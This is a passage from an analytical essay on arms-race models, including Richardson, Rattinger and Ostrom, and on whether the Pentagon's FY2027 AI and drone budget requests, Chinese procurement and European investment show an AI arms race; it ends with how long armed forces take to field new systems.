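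His states are still single decision-makers that never fail to pass a budget. When an attacker needs 1.5 times as many arms and each state has two units, both must build again to be safe. If a dispute in one legislature blocks that year's purchase, the rival will have three units to two, which is just enough to win. A model of real governments would have to allow for such failures and for rivals that might anticipate them.

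### Last year's budget

Much military spending pays for existing commitments, including salaries, pensions, maintenance and weapons under contract. A ministry preparing a new budget usually starts with the old one and asks for a little more. Asking for too little may lead the treasury to conclude that the ministry needs less, while asking for too much invites a deep cut. If the ministry always asks for 10 per cent more than last year's budget and the legislature always cuts the request by 5 per cent, spending grows by 4.5 per cent a year, whatever a rival does.

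*A Theory of the Budgetary Process* reported evidence for such routines in the United States. It compared what more than half of the non-defence agencies requested from 1947 to 1963 with what Congress granted them, and found that simple, stable rules reproduced the results. The political scientist Hans Rattinger accepted an argument by the budget scholar John Crecine that defence relies on these shortcuts even more than other fields. Planning the whole defence budget from first principles is extremely complicated, and politicians can do little about the large share they have already committed.

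Rattinger (1975), in *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy*, used this idea to test for an arms race between the European members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, from 1950 onwards. He first estimated how much spending would grow through bureaucratic momentum, the growth that follows from the previous year's budget. He then treated only departures from that path as possible reactions to the other alliance. Without this step, two budgets growing independently would have looked like an arms race.

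In a companion paper in German, *Rüstung in Europa*, he reported that the previous year's spending accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in European NATO's spending and 94 per cent of the variation in the Warsaw Pact's. He then tested whether each alliance spent more than its normal amount after the other had accumulated more arms than its own trend predicted. He measured accumulated arms by adding up past spending, without subtracting worn-out or obsolete weapons. Including the reaction to the other alliance explained only a further 0.3 percentage points of the variation for European NATO and 0.2 points for the Warsaw Pact.

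Reaction looked stronger when Rattinger measured the departures as percentages of normal spending. It then accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in European NATO's departures and 10 per cent of the variation in the Warsaw Pact's. Only the NATO result was highly significant. The weaker Warsaw Pact result did not surprise him, because his data left out American arms, which the Soviet Union also had reason to respond to.

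He concluded that budgets grew strongly out of habit, with a fairly weak reaction to the rival on top. The 36 per cent figure deserves caution because it depends on how he drew the normal path. When he assumed exponential growth over time instead of calculating each budget from the last, three of the four correlations became negative, meaning that an alliance tended to spend less than normal when its rival spent more than normal. Rattinger set these results aside because they contradicted the reaction model, but a sceptic could count them as evidence against it.

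The 92 and 94 per cent figures are also weaker evidence for habit than they seem, because almost any slowly changing quantity will be close to its value a year earlier, whatever drives it. Rattinger's *Econometrics and Arms Races* (1976) discusses a statistical problem that can further exaggerate the influence of past spending. If half of a country's spending level carries over from one year to the next, and half of any outside disturbance does too, an ordinary regression on last year's spending will put the carry-over at 0.8 instead of 0.5, even with unlimited data. An analyst could therefore mistake the effect of a long war scare for bureaucratic momentum.

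### From a rival's budget to one's own

While Rattinger was studying Europe, the political scientist Charles Ostrom compared two models of American defence spending in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models* (1977). One was a Richardson-type arms-race model, and the other was based on the budget rules that American agencies and Congress seemed to follow. Neither forecast spending better than a naive rule with no theory of what governments were trying to do. The comparison therefore gave no reason to prefer the arms-race model, or to think that a more detailed model of the bureaucracy would predict better than extrapolating from past spending.

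Ostrom then combined the two approaches in *A Reactive Linkage Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policymaking Process* (1978). In his model, the armed services respond to the amount they expect the Soviet Union to spend, and the president, Congress and the Department of Defense then alter the size and timing of that response. A rival can still affect the budget, but only through offices with their own interests and rules.

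These offices can determine whether a race settles. Suppose that, for every unit of Soviet arms, the services ask for an extra 0.5 units a year. The president approves 80 per cent of the request, Congress grants 90 per cent of what he approves, and the department spends 90 per cent of what Congress grants. In Richardson's equation, k is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.32. If the Soviet reaction, l, is 0.3 and the other numbers are the same as in the first example, both arsenals grow without limit. If Congress grants only 70 per cent, k falls to about 0.25 and the arsenals settle at roughly 38 and 42. These shares are invented, but they show how a routine cut by one legislature could change the course of an arms race.

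Ostrom estimated his model on American budgets from 1954 to 1973. The equations explained much of the variation, and the whole model reproduced the historical figures very accurately. But spending in those years usually resembled the year before, so this accuracy does not show that the model could have predicted the effect of a new rival or a new technology. Ostrom also found that war, the president's party and negative public opinion each influenced only some steps in the budget process. A single figure for how "the United States" responds to a rival would hide those differences.

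Other researchers have also struggled to find reliable reaction equations. In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) tested whether a rival's past spending improved a forecast based on the country's own past spending in twelve supposed arms races. They found that the two countries' spending was independent in most cases. Where they found a connection, it did not take the form Richardson's equations predict. *Arms Race and Military Expenditure Models* (1980), a review of studies mainly from the 1970s, concluded that bureaucratic models often predicted better than Richardson-type ones.

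India and Pakistan were for a long time a promising exception. According to Smith, *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) discussed evidence that the two countries' military spending followed a fairly stable pattern of reaction from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seemed to break down after that, about the time both countries went nuclear. Even if the earlier pattern was real, it would have misled an analyst who used it to forecast later spending.

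### Telling reaction from habit

Richardson tested his model on military spending by Europe's two rival alliances from 1908 to 1914. He found exponential growth and took it as support for the model. But each alliance's spending could have grown the same way without either reacting to the other. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that different causes would produce the same data.

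Suppose two countries each spend 10 and raise their budgets by 5 per cent a year out of habit. After ten years each spends 16.3, and the two budgets have been equal every year. The figures would be the same if each country instead added 5 per cent of its rival's previous budget to its own, because both started at 10. They would also be the same if each country copied the percentage by which its rival's budget last grew. Even with more precise data, we could not tell which rule the countries were following.

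The rules give different results only if one country does something different. The table shows what one country would spend after ten years if the other froze its budget at 10.

| How the second country sets its budget | If the first keeps growing | If the first freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5% to its own last budget | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Adds 5% of its rival's last budget | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| Copies its rival's last growth rate | 16.3 | 10.5 |

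Restraint has no effect on a country that follows habit. It has a large effect on one that copies growth rates, but only a modest effect on one that reacts to the size of its rival's budget. In the last case, the second country would spend 11.5 after three years, compared with 11.6 under pure habit. Real budgets vary by much more than that for other reasons, so a government that tried restraint for one electoral term could wrongly conclude that its rival was not reacting.

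Rattinger's method uses years when one side departs from its usual growth as smaller, natural versions of this experiment. But both sides may depart from their usual growth for the same reason. A recession could cut both budgets, or a third country could frighten both governments. If one of them has a slower budget calendar, its increase will appear a year later and look like a reaction to the other.

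The choice of data can also affect the answer. Shishko (1977), in *Defense budget interactions revisited*, re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese defence budgets after the CIA revised its figures for Soviet spending. He tried two statistical techniques, and neither produced estimates that could help the United States choose a long-term strategy. The revision also makes it unclear which figures such a model should use. American officials made their earlier decisions without the corrected figures, so the older, less accurate ones may better indicate what they were reacting to.

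Smith warns that analysts choose so many details, including the measure of arms, the period and the form of the equation, that they can keep searching until the results confirm what they already believe. The same freedom makes a finding of no reaction hard to interpret, because the governments may not have been reacting or the analyst may have measured the wrong thing.

### The case against habit

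A government's reaction to a rival may be hard to see in its total military spending. If it fears a rival's new weapon, it might spend more on research and leave its pay and maintenance budgets unchanged. Suppose research makes up 10 per cent of its military spending. Raising research spending by half would increase the total by only 5 per cent, or not at all if the money came from other military programmes.

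The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought that American budgets under Presidents Truman and Eisenhower were subject to such a limit. By Rattinger's account, Huntington believed that officials subtracted the cost of civilian programmes from the money they expected to have and gave the rest to the armed forces, which then had to compete for shares of a fixed sum. Under that rule, an alarming Soviet weapon could change what the United States bought without changing how much it spent, and a test that used only total spending would not detect the reaction.

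Koubi (1999) found in *Military Technology Races* that spending on research and development fitted a concern for the balance of power. Her example of what a technological race can put at stake is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which could have greatly reduced the value of Soviet nuclear forces if it had succeeded. Governments have good reason to watch a rival's research closely when one advance could have that effect, even if the rest of their spending follows routine.

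Research races may also differ from Richardson's model. In an earlier theoretical paper, *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998), Koubi found that countries tend to put more resources into a new weapon when they are level with each other. The leader outspends the follower, but both spend more as the follower catches up. A country's reaction therefore depends on how close the race is, rather than on the size of its rival's arsenal as in Richardson's equations, so a weaker country could make its rival spend more by narrowing the gap.

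McGinnis (1991), in *Richardson, Rationality, and Restrictive Models of Arms Races*, agreed that Richardson and many of his successors had paid too little attention to domestic politics. His more fundamental objection was that researchers had been wrong to take statistical tests literally when comparing the strength of external and internal causes. He proposed simple rational choice models that would be less restrictive than Richardson's and allow implicitly for the complexities of a rivalry.

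Budget momentum and reaction to a rival are hard to separate. Suppose a war scare leads a government to raise military spending by 20 per cent and build new bases. Each year for the next ten years, the ministry asks for the previous year's amount plus a little more. A method like Rattinger's would count nearly all of that later spending as momentum, although the rival caused the original increase. Rattinger noted that increases made in a crisis are usually permanent. He also accepted that neither momentum nor reaction explains why a state arms in the first place.

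Conversely, a ministry that wants more money can point to whichever of its rival's programmes best supports the request. The rival is part of the explanation, because the argument would fail without it, but the ministry's interest helped decide which threat reached the cabinet. The increases in European defence spending since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 show both influences. CSIS's *Defense Budgets in an Uncertain Security Environment* judges that spending decisions still reflect political and economic realities as much as strategic needs. Attributing 60 per cent of an increase to Russia and 40 per cent to domestic politics would be falsely precise, because each influence works partly through the other.

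The distinction is still useful for policy despite McGinnis's objection. A government considering restraint needs to know how its rival would respond, not what share of the rival's past spending was due to fear. Even a budget that began as a reaction to that government may continue after that government holds back, if factories, careers and constituencies have come to depend on it.

### When the arms are software

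An arms-race model of military AI needs something to count, and software is hard to count. Missiles can be counted one by one, but an armed force can copy a targeting program onto a thousand drones at little cost. An update can improve all of them overnight, and a rival's new tactic can make them all less useful. Spending is a poor substitute because, as Smith points out, it measures what goes into a force, and countries differ in how much capability they get for their money.

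Richardson's terms would also need new meanings. The number a might include obsolescence, because an AI model that was impressive two years ago may now be worth little. The simplest version of Fearon's model would need changing too, since it assumes that weapons last for ever. If each side's software loses its value quickly, two states may never have enough to safely stop building. They would have to keep spending just to stay level, and a missed budget would matter more.

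Civilian firms pay for part of the technology, which weakens the connection between military budgets and military AI. If commercial progress gives each side in the first Richardson example one extra unit of capability a year, both countries settle at 20 instead of 10, although neither has become more afraid or more hostile. If g and h then fell to zero, so that the governments armed only in reaction to each other, they would still settle at 10. Someone who saw only the growing capability might call it an arms race, but a treaty that limited military budgets would not remove this source of growth.

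Commercial progress also makes the identification problem worse. If a better commercial AI model appears and both armed forces buy systems based on it, their spending will rise together. The two governments may be reacting to the same product instead of to each other. To test this, an analyst would have to include commercial progress in the equations, which is about as hard to measure as military AI.

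A reaction to AI could easily be too small to detect in a total defence budget. Suppose AI makes up 1 per cent of a country's military spending and the government doubles it because of a rival. Total spending rises by at most 1 per cent. Even after Rattinger allowed for reaction, his predictions of how far European NATO would depart from its normal spending had a standard error of about 4.5 per cent. An analyst would need figures for AI spending itself, and most such figures cover only a short period. Rattinger calculated that a model with six annual observations and four explanatory variables would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the variation to be statistically significant at the usual level. A good fit over a few years of AI spending would therefore be weak evidence of a reaction.

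Richardson's equations also assume that each added unit of arms slows further buildup by as much as the last. According to Smith, Brito and Intriligator argued in a 1999 paper that new military technologies may instead bring increasing returns, with each addition making the next more worthwhile. This could apply to AI if systems already in use supply data that improve later ones, or if a costly model becomes cheaper per use as more units adopt it.

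With increasing returns, the same two countries could settle at more than one level. In the first example, k and l are 0.2 and a and b are 0.3. If a and b instead fell to 0.24 once a country had more than 20 units, two countries that started with few arms would still settle at 10. If a crisis pushed both above 20, they would settle at 25 and stay there after the crisis had passed. Brito and Intriligator thought that arms control might move rivals from a high level to a low one. Here, an agreement that brought both countries below 20 would let them return to 10 without further agreed cuts, but if it stopped at 21, they would build back up to 25.

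Brito and Intriligator expected that increasing returns would strengthen the leading country in its chosen technology and give weaker rivals a reason to choose a different one. Richardson's equations can allow for this, since x and y need not measure the same kind of weapon. If one country builds software to find missile launchers, its rival may respond with decoys, more launchers or looser launch rules. A study that compared only the two countries' AI budgets would miss this change in the rival's nuclear forces.

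The best evidence of reaction would come from events that disrupted one side's AI programme for reasons unrelated to its rival, such as a legislature missing a budget deadline or a contractor going bankrupt. An analyst could then check whether the rival slowed its own programme or moved money elsewhere. The rival could respond only if it knew about the disruption and had time to change its budget, so the lack of a quick response would not prove that it was spending out of habit. Officials' earlier statements would help show what they had intended to spend.

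## Reading military AI budgets

To test for an AI arms race, an analyst needs figures for AI spending, because a reaction to a rival's AI could be too small to notice in a total defence budget. Such figures seldom come ready to use, and each step in preparing and comparing them can change the result of the test. The analyst has to decide what counts as AI, separate the money a government has requested from the money it has received and spent, and then compare the result with past spending, the whole defence budget and the rival's spending.

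Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, has used budget figures to argue that there is no AI arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he used the academic definition of an arms race, which is above-normal defence spending driven by competition between two countries. Bloomberg had searched the Pentagon's budget a couple of years earlier and estimated that AI made up about 1 per cent of it. "That's not even a priority," Scharre said. He sees instead a competition to adopt AI, in which success depends on finding good uses for technology available to both sides.

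Six months later, in April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI, about 4 per cent of its budget request, and described its plans "to win the AI arms race". Whether this overturns Scharre's argument depends on what the money would buy and whether Congress provides it.

### What counts as AI

The $58.5 billion figure comes from the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) of the Department of War, the Trump administration's second name for the Department of Defense. In one chapter, the figure covers AI and joint command and control, the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. In another, the department labels the same sum only as AI.

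The largest item is $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure, mainly government-owned data centres. Another $6.8 billion would build AI into equipment and everyday work, $2.3 billion would go to two command systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, and $2.2 billion would pay for research. AI's share of the request, calculated from the Pentagon's own numbers, depends on which items an analyst counts. It is 0.6 per cent with only the research and the $6.8 billion, and 7.8 per cent with the whole $58.5 billion plus the separate $54.0 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems".

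Spending on autonomy is a poor substitute for spending on AI, because a remotely piloted drone may contain very little AI. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Pentagon divides a $53.6 billion drone initiative into five parts:

- $16.9 billion for uncrewed vehicles and for encouraging manufacturers to expand
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones
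- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers
- $4.5 billion for the software and controls that let vehicles work together
- $4.3 billion for operators, exercises and support

The part closest to AI is the software, which makes up 8 per cent of the total.

Other AI spending is hard to find. The cost of target-recognition software in a missile is usually part of the missile's price, and an office may pay for a commercial chatbot from its operating budget. Scharre said that the Pentagon had no good figure for its own AI spending.

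The published categories also overlap. Adding the $53.6 billion drone initiative, the $54.0 billion for autonomy and the $20.6 billion for defences against drones gives $128.2 billion, but this counts the initiative twice. The autonomy figure already includes $39.2 billion of it and the figure for defences includes the other $14.4 billion, so the true total is $74.6 billion. The slides in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) give the total as "over $74B".

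The right definition depends on the question. The $46.0 billion for data centres is a poor guide to whether the United States could follow a Chinese missile launcher. The $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network is less than 0.2 per cent of the request, but it is much more relevant because that task requires getting sensor data to a weapon quickly.

### Money requested, granted and spent

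A budget request is only a proposal. Congress grants money in an appropriation, which can be larger or smaller than the request. The Pentagon then commits the money by signing contracts, and the contractors may not receive all of it for years. For fiscal year 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, Congress appropriated $839.2 billion in the main defence bill, $8.4 billion more than the Pentagon had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). The Pentagon's total for the year was $1,009.1 billion, including other regular appropriations, such as military construction, and $151.5 billion from a separate law passed in July 2025.

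Congress passed the July 2025 law through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The administration was counting on another reconciliation law for $350 billion, or 24 per cent, of its $1,450 billion request for fiscal 2027. The share is far higher for AI and autonomy.

| Fiscal 2027 request | Total ($bn) | From reconciliation ($bn) | From ordinary appropriations ($bn) | Share of all ordinary appropriations requested |
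|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with joint command and control | 58.5 | 46.0 | 12.5 | 1.1% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 39.2 | 14.8 | 1.3% |
| Defences against drones | 20.6 | 14.4 | 6.2 | 0.6% |

The ordinary AI figure may be even smaller. The reconciliation request contains two other AI items worth $2.9 billion. If the $58.5 billion includes them, only $9.6 billion would come from ordinary appropriations, or 0.9 per cent.

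By December 2026 the reconciliation money looked unlikely to arrive in full. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reports that the House passed a budget plan in July with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion, and that the Senate's version had the same amount. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

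Senators tried to preserve part of the reconciliation request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their ordinary defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile-defence programme, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and an extra $5 billion for drones and counter-drone defences. If the $40.6 billion it lists for new multi-year munitions contracts also comes from the reconciliation request, these items total about $61 billion, which would leave roughly $8 billion for everything else, including the $46.0 billion computing project.

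The drone figures shrink in the same way. ExecutiveGov reports that the $74 billion request for drones and defences against them would triple the fiscal 2026 level, which must have been about $25 billion. The ordinary part of the request is $21.0 billion. If the committee funds that part in full and adds its extra $5 billion, the total would be about $26 billion, barely more than in fiscal 2026.

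Figures for autonomy alone show the same pattern. Pentagon officials requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026, compared with $14.8 billion in ordinary appropriations for fiscal 2027, although the two categories may not match exactly. Neither year has a simple enacted figure for AI, because Congress grants money by account and programme, not by technology. Analysts have to add up the total line by line and can easily miss some of it. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* found $4.2 billion for the computing project in the procurement tables, so the other $41.8 billion must be in other accounts.

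The $46.0 billion is a multi-year investment, so even if Congress funded the request in full, the Pentagon would not be spending 4 per cent of its budget on AI every year. The Pentagon can sign contracts with money from the July 2025 law until fiscal 2029. If it spent the $46.0 billion evenly over five years, total AI spending would be about $21.7 billion a year, or 1.9 per cent of a budget in which the rest of the reconciliation money is spread out in the same way.

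### China and Europe

China announces a total defence budget each year but gives little detail, so outside analysts look for AI spending in procurement notices. Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies publish many of these to invite bids or announce a winner. An analyst collects the notices, searches them for AI-related terms, removes false matches and adds up the prices. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used this method in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). They identified 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was about 0.9 per cent of China's official defence budget of about $180 billion, close to Bloomberg's figure for the United States.

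The similarity could be a coincidence. Public notices leave out secret purchases and research inside state institutes, and some notices list no price. Sellers may also call ordinary software "intelligent" because buyers want to hear it. A change in secrecy can hide a change in spending. Suppose China spends $2 billion and half of it appears in public notices. If spending doubles to $4 billion while the visible share falls to a quarter, an analyst will see $1 billion in both years and conclude that spending has not changed.

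Comparing the Chinese estimate for 2020 with the American request for 2027 would be misleading. The request is 37 times as large, but the estimate is a minimum for past purchases, and Congress is unlikely to grant the request. The two countries also pay different prices for engineers and equipment. A fair comparison would use the same years and the same definition, and would count only signed contracts.

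Unlike large budget totals, a procurement notice can show which unit wants to buy which product, so an analyst can distinguish software for tracking submarines from software for managing a warehouse. For questions about strategic stability, a dozen such notices may be more useful than a reliable national total.

Europe's military AI spending is hard to track because it is spread across many defence budgets and governments define AI differently. Private investment is easier to follow. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a Chatham House paper, cites estimates that venture-backed defence start-ups in Europe and the United States raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Overall private investment in defence exceeded $48 billion in 2025. These sums are separate from military spending, and adding them to defence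 budgets would count some money twice, once when an investor pays for a product's development and again when a ministry buys it.

Bego also says that governments around the world want their own AI partly because they fear depending on foreign suppliers, including American ones. A two-country model of an arms race leaves out this motive. A European government might spend more on military AI because it trusts Washington less, even if it sees no change in Russia or China. In Richardson's equations, this distrust would belong in the constant he called grievance, not in the term for the reaction to a rival.

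### Is this an arms race?

Scharre's definition requires that spending be above normal and that competition be the cause. American military spending as a whole may soon meet the first condition. Ordinary appropriations grew by 1.1 per cent between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, but the Pentagon asked for 28 per cent more in fiscal 2027, and the Senate committee's bill comes close to that. AI would account for little of the growth. Even if the whole $58.5 billion for AI were new money, it would make up only 13 per cent of the $440.9 billion increase the Pentagon requested.

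The 1 per cent figure no longer reflects what the Pentagon wants, but it still looks about right for what the Pentagon is likely to get. Scharre had said that the Pentagon's real priority was the F-35, not AI. The Senate committee's bill includes $14.0 billion for the F-35, slightly more than the $12.5 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in ordinary appropriations. With the reconciliation money, AI would receive four times as much as the F-35.

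But AI's share of the budget is a weak test for an arms race, because Scharre's definition concerns growth and its cause. A programme could start at 0.25 per cent of a budget, double in each of two years in response to a rival and still reach only 1 per cent. A single large purchase of data centres could push the share to 4 per cent without a race. An analyst would need several years of figures that use the same definition of AI spending to tell these cases apart.

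The evidence on causes is mixed. The Pentagon's strategy makes deterring China a priority, and its reference to an arms race implies a rival. However, the Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) connects the request for drones and air defences to their use in the war with Iran. Presenting the request, Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Learning from recent wars is a different motive from matching a rival's budget. Showing that China and the United States are reacting to each other would require better figures for China.

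The balance between research and purchases also partly supports Scharre. Koubi's work on technology races suggests that close rivals should put more into research. But AI research makes up only 4 per cent of the Pentagon's AI request, and the Army would cut its overall science and technology budget from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion, according to MeriTalk. Most of the AI money would go to computing power, and much of the rest to putting existing AI to use. Scharre estimates that the American armed forces are at least five years behind the best commercial AI, so it would make little military difference if one country's companies were a few months ahead.

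A critic could still object that cheap software may matter far more than its cost suggests. Scharre himself gives the example of Ukraine, which spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Software can be cheaper still, especially when commercial firms pay for much of its development. Bego reports that large American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, over five times the Pentagon's whole AI request. In the example of the 20 launchers, an inexpensive update to the tracking software could more than double the chance of a disarming strike while hardly changing the defence budget.

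This objection weakens any attempt to infer danger or safety from spending. It is compatible with a competition in adoption, because an armed force gains nothing from software it can't use. If Scharre is right, the most informative parts of a budget may be ones that attract little attention, such as training, data and testing.

Scharre also uses "arms race" in a second sense. He worries about "an arms race in speed", in which each side automates its decisions because the other has. This could happen without unusual spending, since a commander can let existing software act without approval by changing an order. Such a race could make a crisis much more dangerous, but it would not show up in budget figures. Bego divides the wider AI race into three races: to develop the most advanced systems, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. People who disagree about whether there is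 an AI arms race may therefore be talking about different competitions.

### Who gains from the spending at home

A government can spend more on military AI because companies, legislators or its own officials want it to, whatever its rivals do. The Pentagon's claim that it must win an arms race is evidence of what its officials thought would persuade Congress. The claim may also be true, but it is not enough to establish that fear of China caused the request. In separate budget slides, the Pentagon promised that its investments would "create hundreds of thousands of jobs". Those investments are $756.8 billion of spending on research and equipment, of which AI is a small part.

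Technology companies and their investors stand to gain from larger budgets. Bego attributes the growth in defence investment largely to the promise of high government spending and to interest in AI's uses in battle. Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all sought defence contracts and presented their work as support for American goals. Bego warns that the armed forces and technology companies could come to depend on each other and form a new "tech–industrial complex". But if investors were responding to an expected rise in budgets, their investment doesn't show that they caused it. The armed forces and technology companies also sometimes want different things, as a recent dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed.

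Bego's discussion of a possible AI bubble suggests a better test. If commercial demand for computing fell, companies that had spent heavily on data centres would have a strong reason to seek government help. If the Pentagon then bought much more computing power although nothing had changed in China, that would be good evidence of industry influence.

American firms have to disclose roughly how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, but these records don't show whether the lobbying changed what Congress did. A company may lobby for a programme that already has plenty of support. The strongest evidence of influence would be money that Congress added against the Pentagon's wishes, for a product whose maker had lobbied for it, when the threat had not changed. The $46.0 billion computing project doesn't meet this test, because the administration proposed it and Congress has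 been reluctant to fund it. Companies may still have influenced the administration before it made the request.

Legislators also want spending in their own districts. Factories and air bases usually provide more lasting local jobs than software does, so if this explanation is right, Congress would protect aircraft before AI. The Senate committee added $1.4 billion for eight transport aircraft for the Air National Guard, which has units in every state, and it moved money for the F-35 into the ordinary budget. Local interests are a plausible explanation for these choices, but there are others. The committee said it moved the F-35 money because the programme needs funding every year, and Rogers wanted any reconciliation bill to fill "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created".

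The evidence of a contest over who controls the money is clearer. According to CSIS, all the reconciliation money for new technology and autonomy would go to accounts managed by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. This would give the office great flexibility but make it harder for Congress to supervise the spending. The Senate committee instead spread its drone money across the armed services. A model that treats the United States as a single actor cannot represent this disagreement, which could affect which drones the country buys even if total spending stays the same.

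Party politics affected the amount of AI funding. CSIS reports that the administration chose reconciliation partly to avoid matching increases in civilian programmes. That choice is a large part of why AI could receive either 4 per cent of the budget or about 1 per cent. Rivalry with China probably helps to explain why the Pentagon wants AI, but it explains much less about how much money arrives, when, and who controls it.

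### How ceilings and late budgets change a forecast

Congress passed a stopgap law instead of a full defence budget before fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. The law funded the government until 11 December (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*). The *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), proposed later, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027.

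A stopgap law mostly continues the previous year's funding. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* says the Pentagon may not use the money to start new programmes, speed up production or begin multi-year purchases, though Congress can make exceptions. CSIS says a stopgap also does not continue money that came from reconciliation. Both limits affect the new computing project, since its procurement line had no money in fiscal 2026 and its fiscal 2027 funding depends on reconciliation. The project gets no money unless Congress makes an exception or passes a new law.

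By CSIS's count, the Pentagon has begun 21 of the last 27 fiscal years under stopgap funding or a government shutdown, so a forecast should assume by default that the budget will be late. Suppose a new AI programme plans to spend $12 billion evenly over the fiscal year but cannot start until 19 March, when 54 per cent of the year remains. If it cannot spend faster than planned, it will spend about $6.4 billion. A model that assumed an on-time budget would overestimate its first-year spending by nearly 90 per cent. Existing programmes can keep spending at their old rate during the delay, which adds to bureaucratic momentum.

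A ceiling on total spending, by contrast, means that more money for one programme leaves less for another. The Senate committee freed money for munitions partly by funding several warships in instalments instead of paying the full cost at the start. The remaining instalments will fall due in later years, when they may leave less money for AI. Hurst has acknowledged that some of the Pentagon's plans may have to move from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026). Anyone who forecasts only one year could mistake a postponement for a cancellation, or miss a cost that Congress has delayed.

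A single predicted figure can also mislead, because Congress may provide all, some or none of the money. Suppose an analyst gives the computing project a 10 per cent chance of receiving its full $46.0 billion, a 30 per cent chance of receiving $5 billion and a 60 per cent chance of receiving nothing. The weighted average is $6.1 billion, which is not one of the possible outcomes. Analysts predicting American capability would do better to work through the three cases separately.

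China may respond to a Pentagon budget request before Congress votes on it. Its planners could read in April that the Pentagon wanted $58.5 billion to win an AI arms race, and raise their own spending. If Congress then refused most of the money, an analyst who later compared the two countries' actual spending would see no large American increase and might conclude that China had raised its spending out of habit. A test for reaction should therefore use the figures the rival could see when it decided, while a forecast of what the American armed forces will have should use the money Congress grants.

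## Predicting what armed forces will field, and when

Congressional funding does not always produce weapons that soldiers use. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative, which promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that the initiative had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. An analyst who used the promised number in a model would have overestimated the force several times over.

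A stability analysis needs a forecast of what will be in service, because leaders cannot use a prototype in war. Researchers give three main explanations of what holds a military innovation back, and these lead to different forecasts. The obstacle may be the money and reorganisation the innovation requires, resistance from offices that stand to lose by it, or a shortage of the data and judgement that AI needs.

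### How long fielding has taken

The simplest forecast uses the average of past cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019), Andrew Imbrie, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the Pentagon took more than seven years on average to get from a concept to initial operating capability, the point at which a first unit can use the system.

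Individual cases vary widely. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes the first four in the table. A Pentagon official described the fifth to the New York Times, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

| System | Start | In use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence | Contract, 1992 | 2008 | 16 years |
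| New Army fitness test | Development, 2013 | 2025 | 12 years |
| Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter | Contract, 2012 | 2019 | 7 years |
| LUCAS attack drone | Contract, 2025 | 2026 | Under a year |
| A Google Gemini language model | Commercial release | 2026 | 4 days |

An average of these five cases would be useless. The fitness test needed no new technology, but units struggled with the logistics and Congress got involved. The Gemini model presumably took four days because the network, the contract and the users were already in place. LUCAS is a copy of an Iranian drone, so its maker did not have to invent it. A forecaster should look for past systems that were slow for the same reason the new one is likely to be.

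### The price in money and reorganisation

According to Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, who adopts a military innovation and how soon depends on what it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. A navy that can afford an aircraft carrier, for example, must also learn to coordinate ships and aircraft in ways that no navy did before carriers existed. Forces that are committed to one task and reluctant to experiment have the most trouble.

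The theory predicts that an expensive system that fits existing routines, such as a data centre for intelligence analysts, will reach rich states first and fairly quickly. It also predicts that a cheap system that disrupts routines may spread first among small or desperate forces, even though rich ones can also afford it. Ukraine fits the second case. One firm there sells AI guidance modules for drones at $300 each. Senior Ukrainian commanders at first resisted small drones, but gave way because the alternative was losing more ground.

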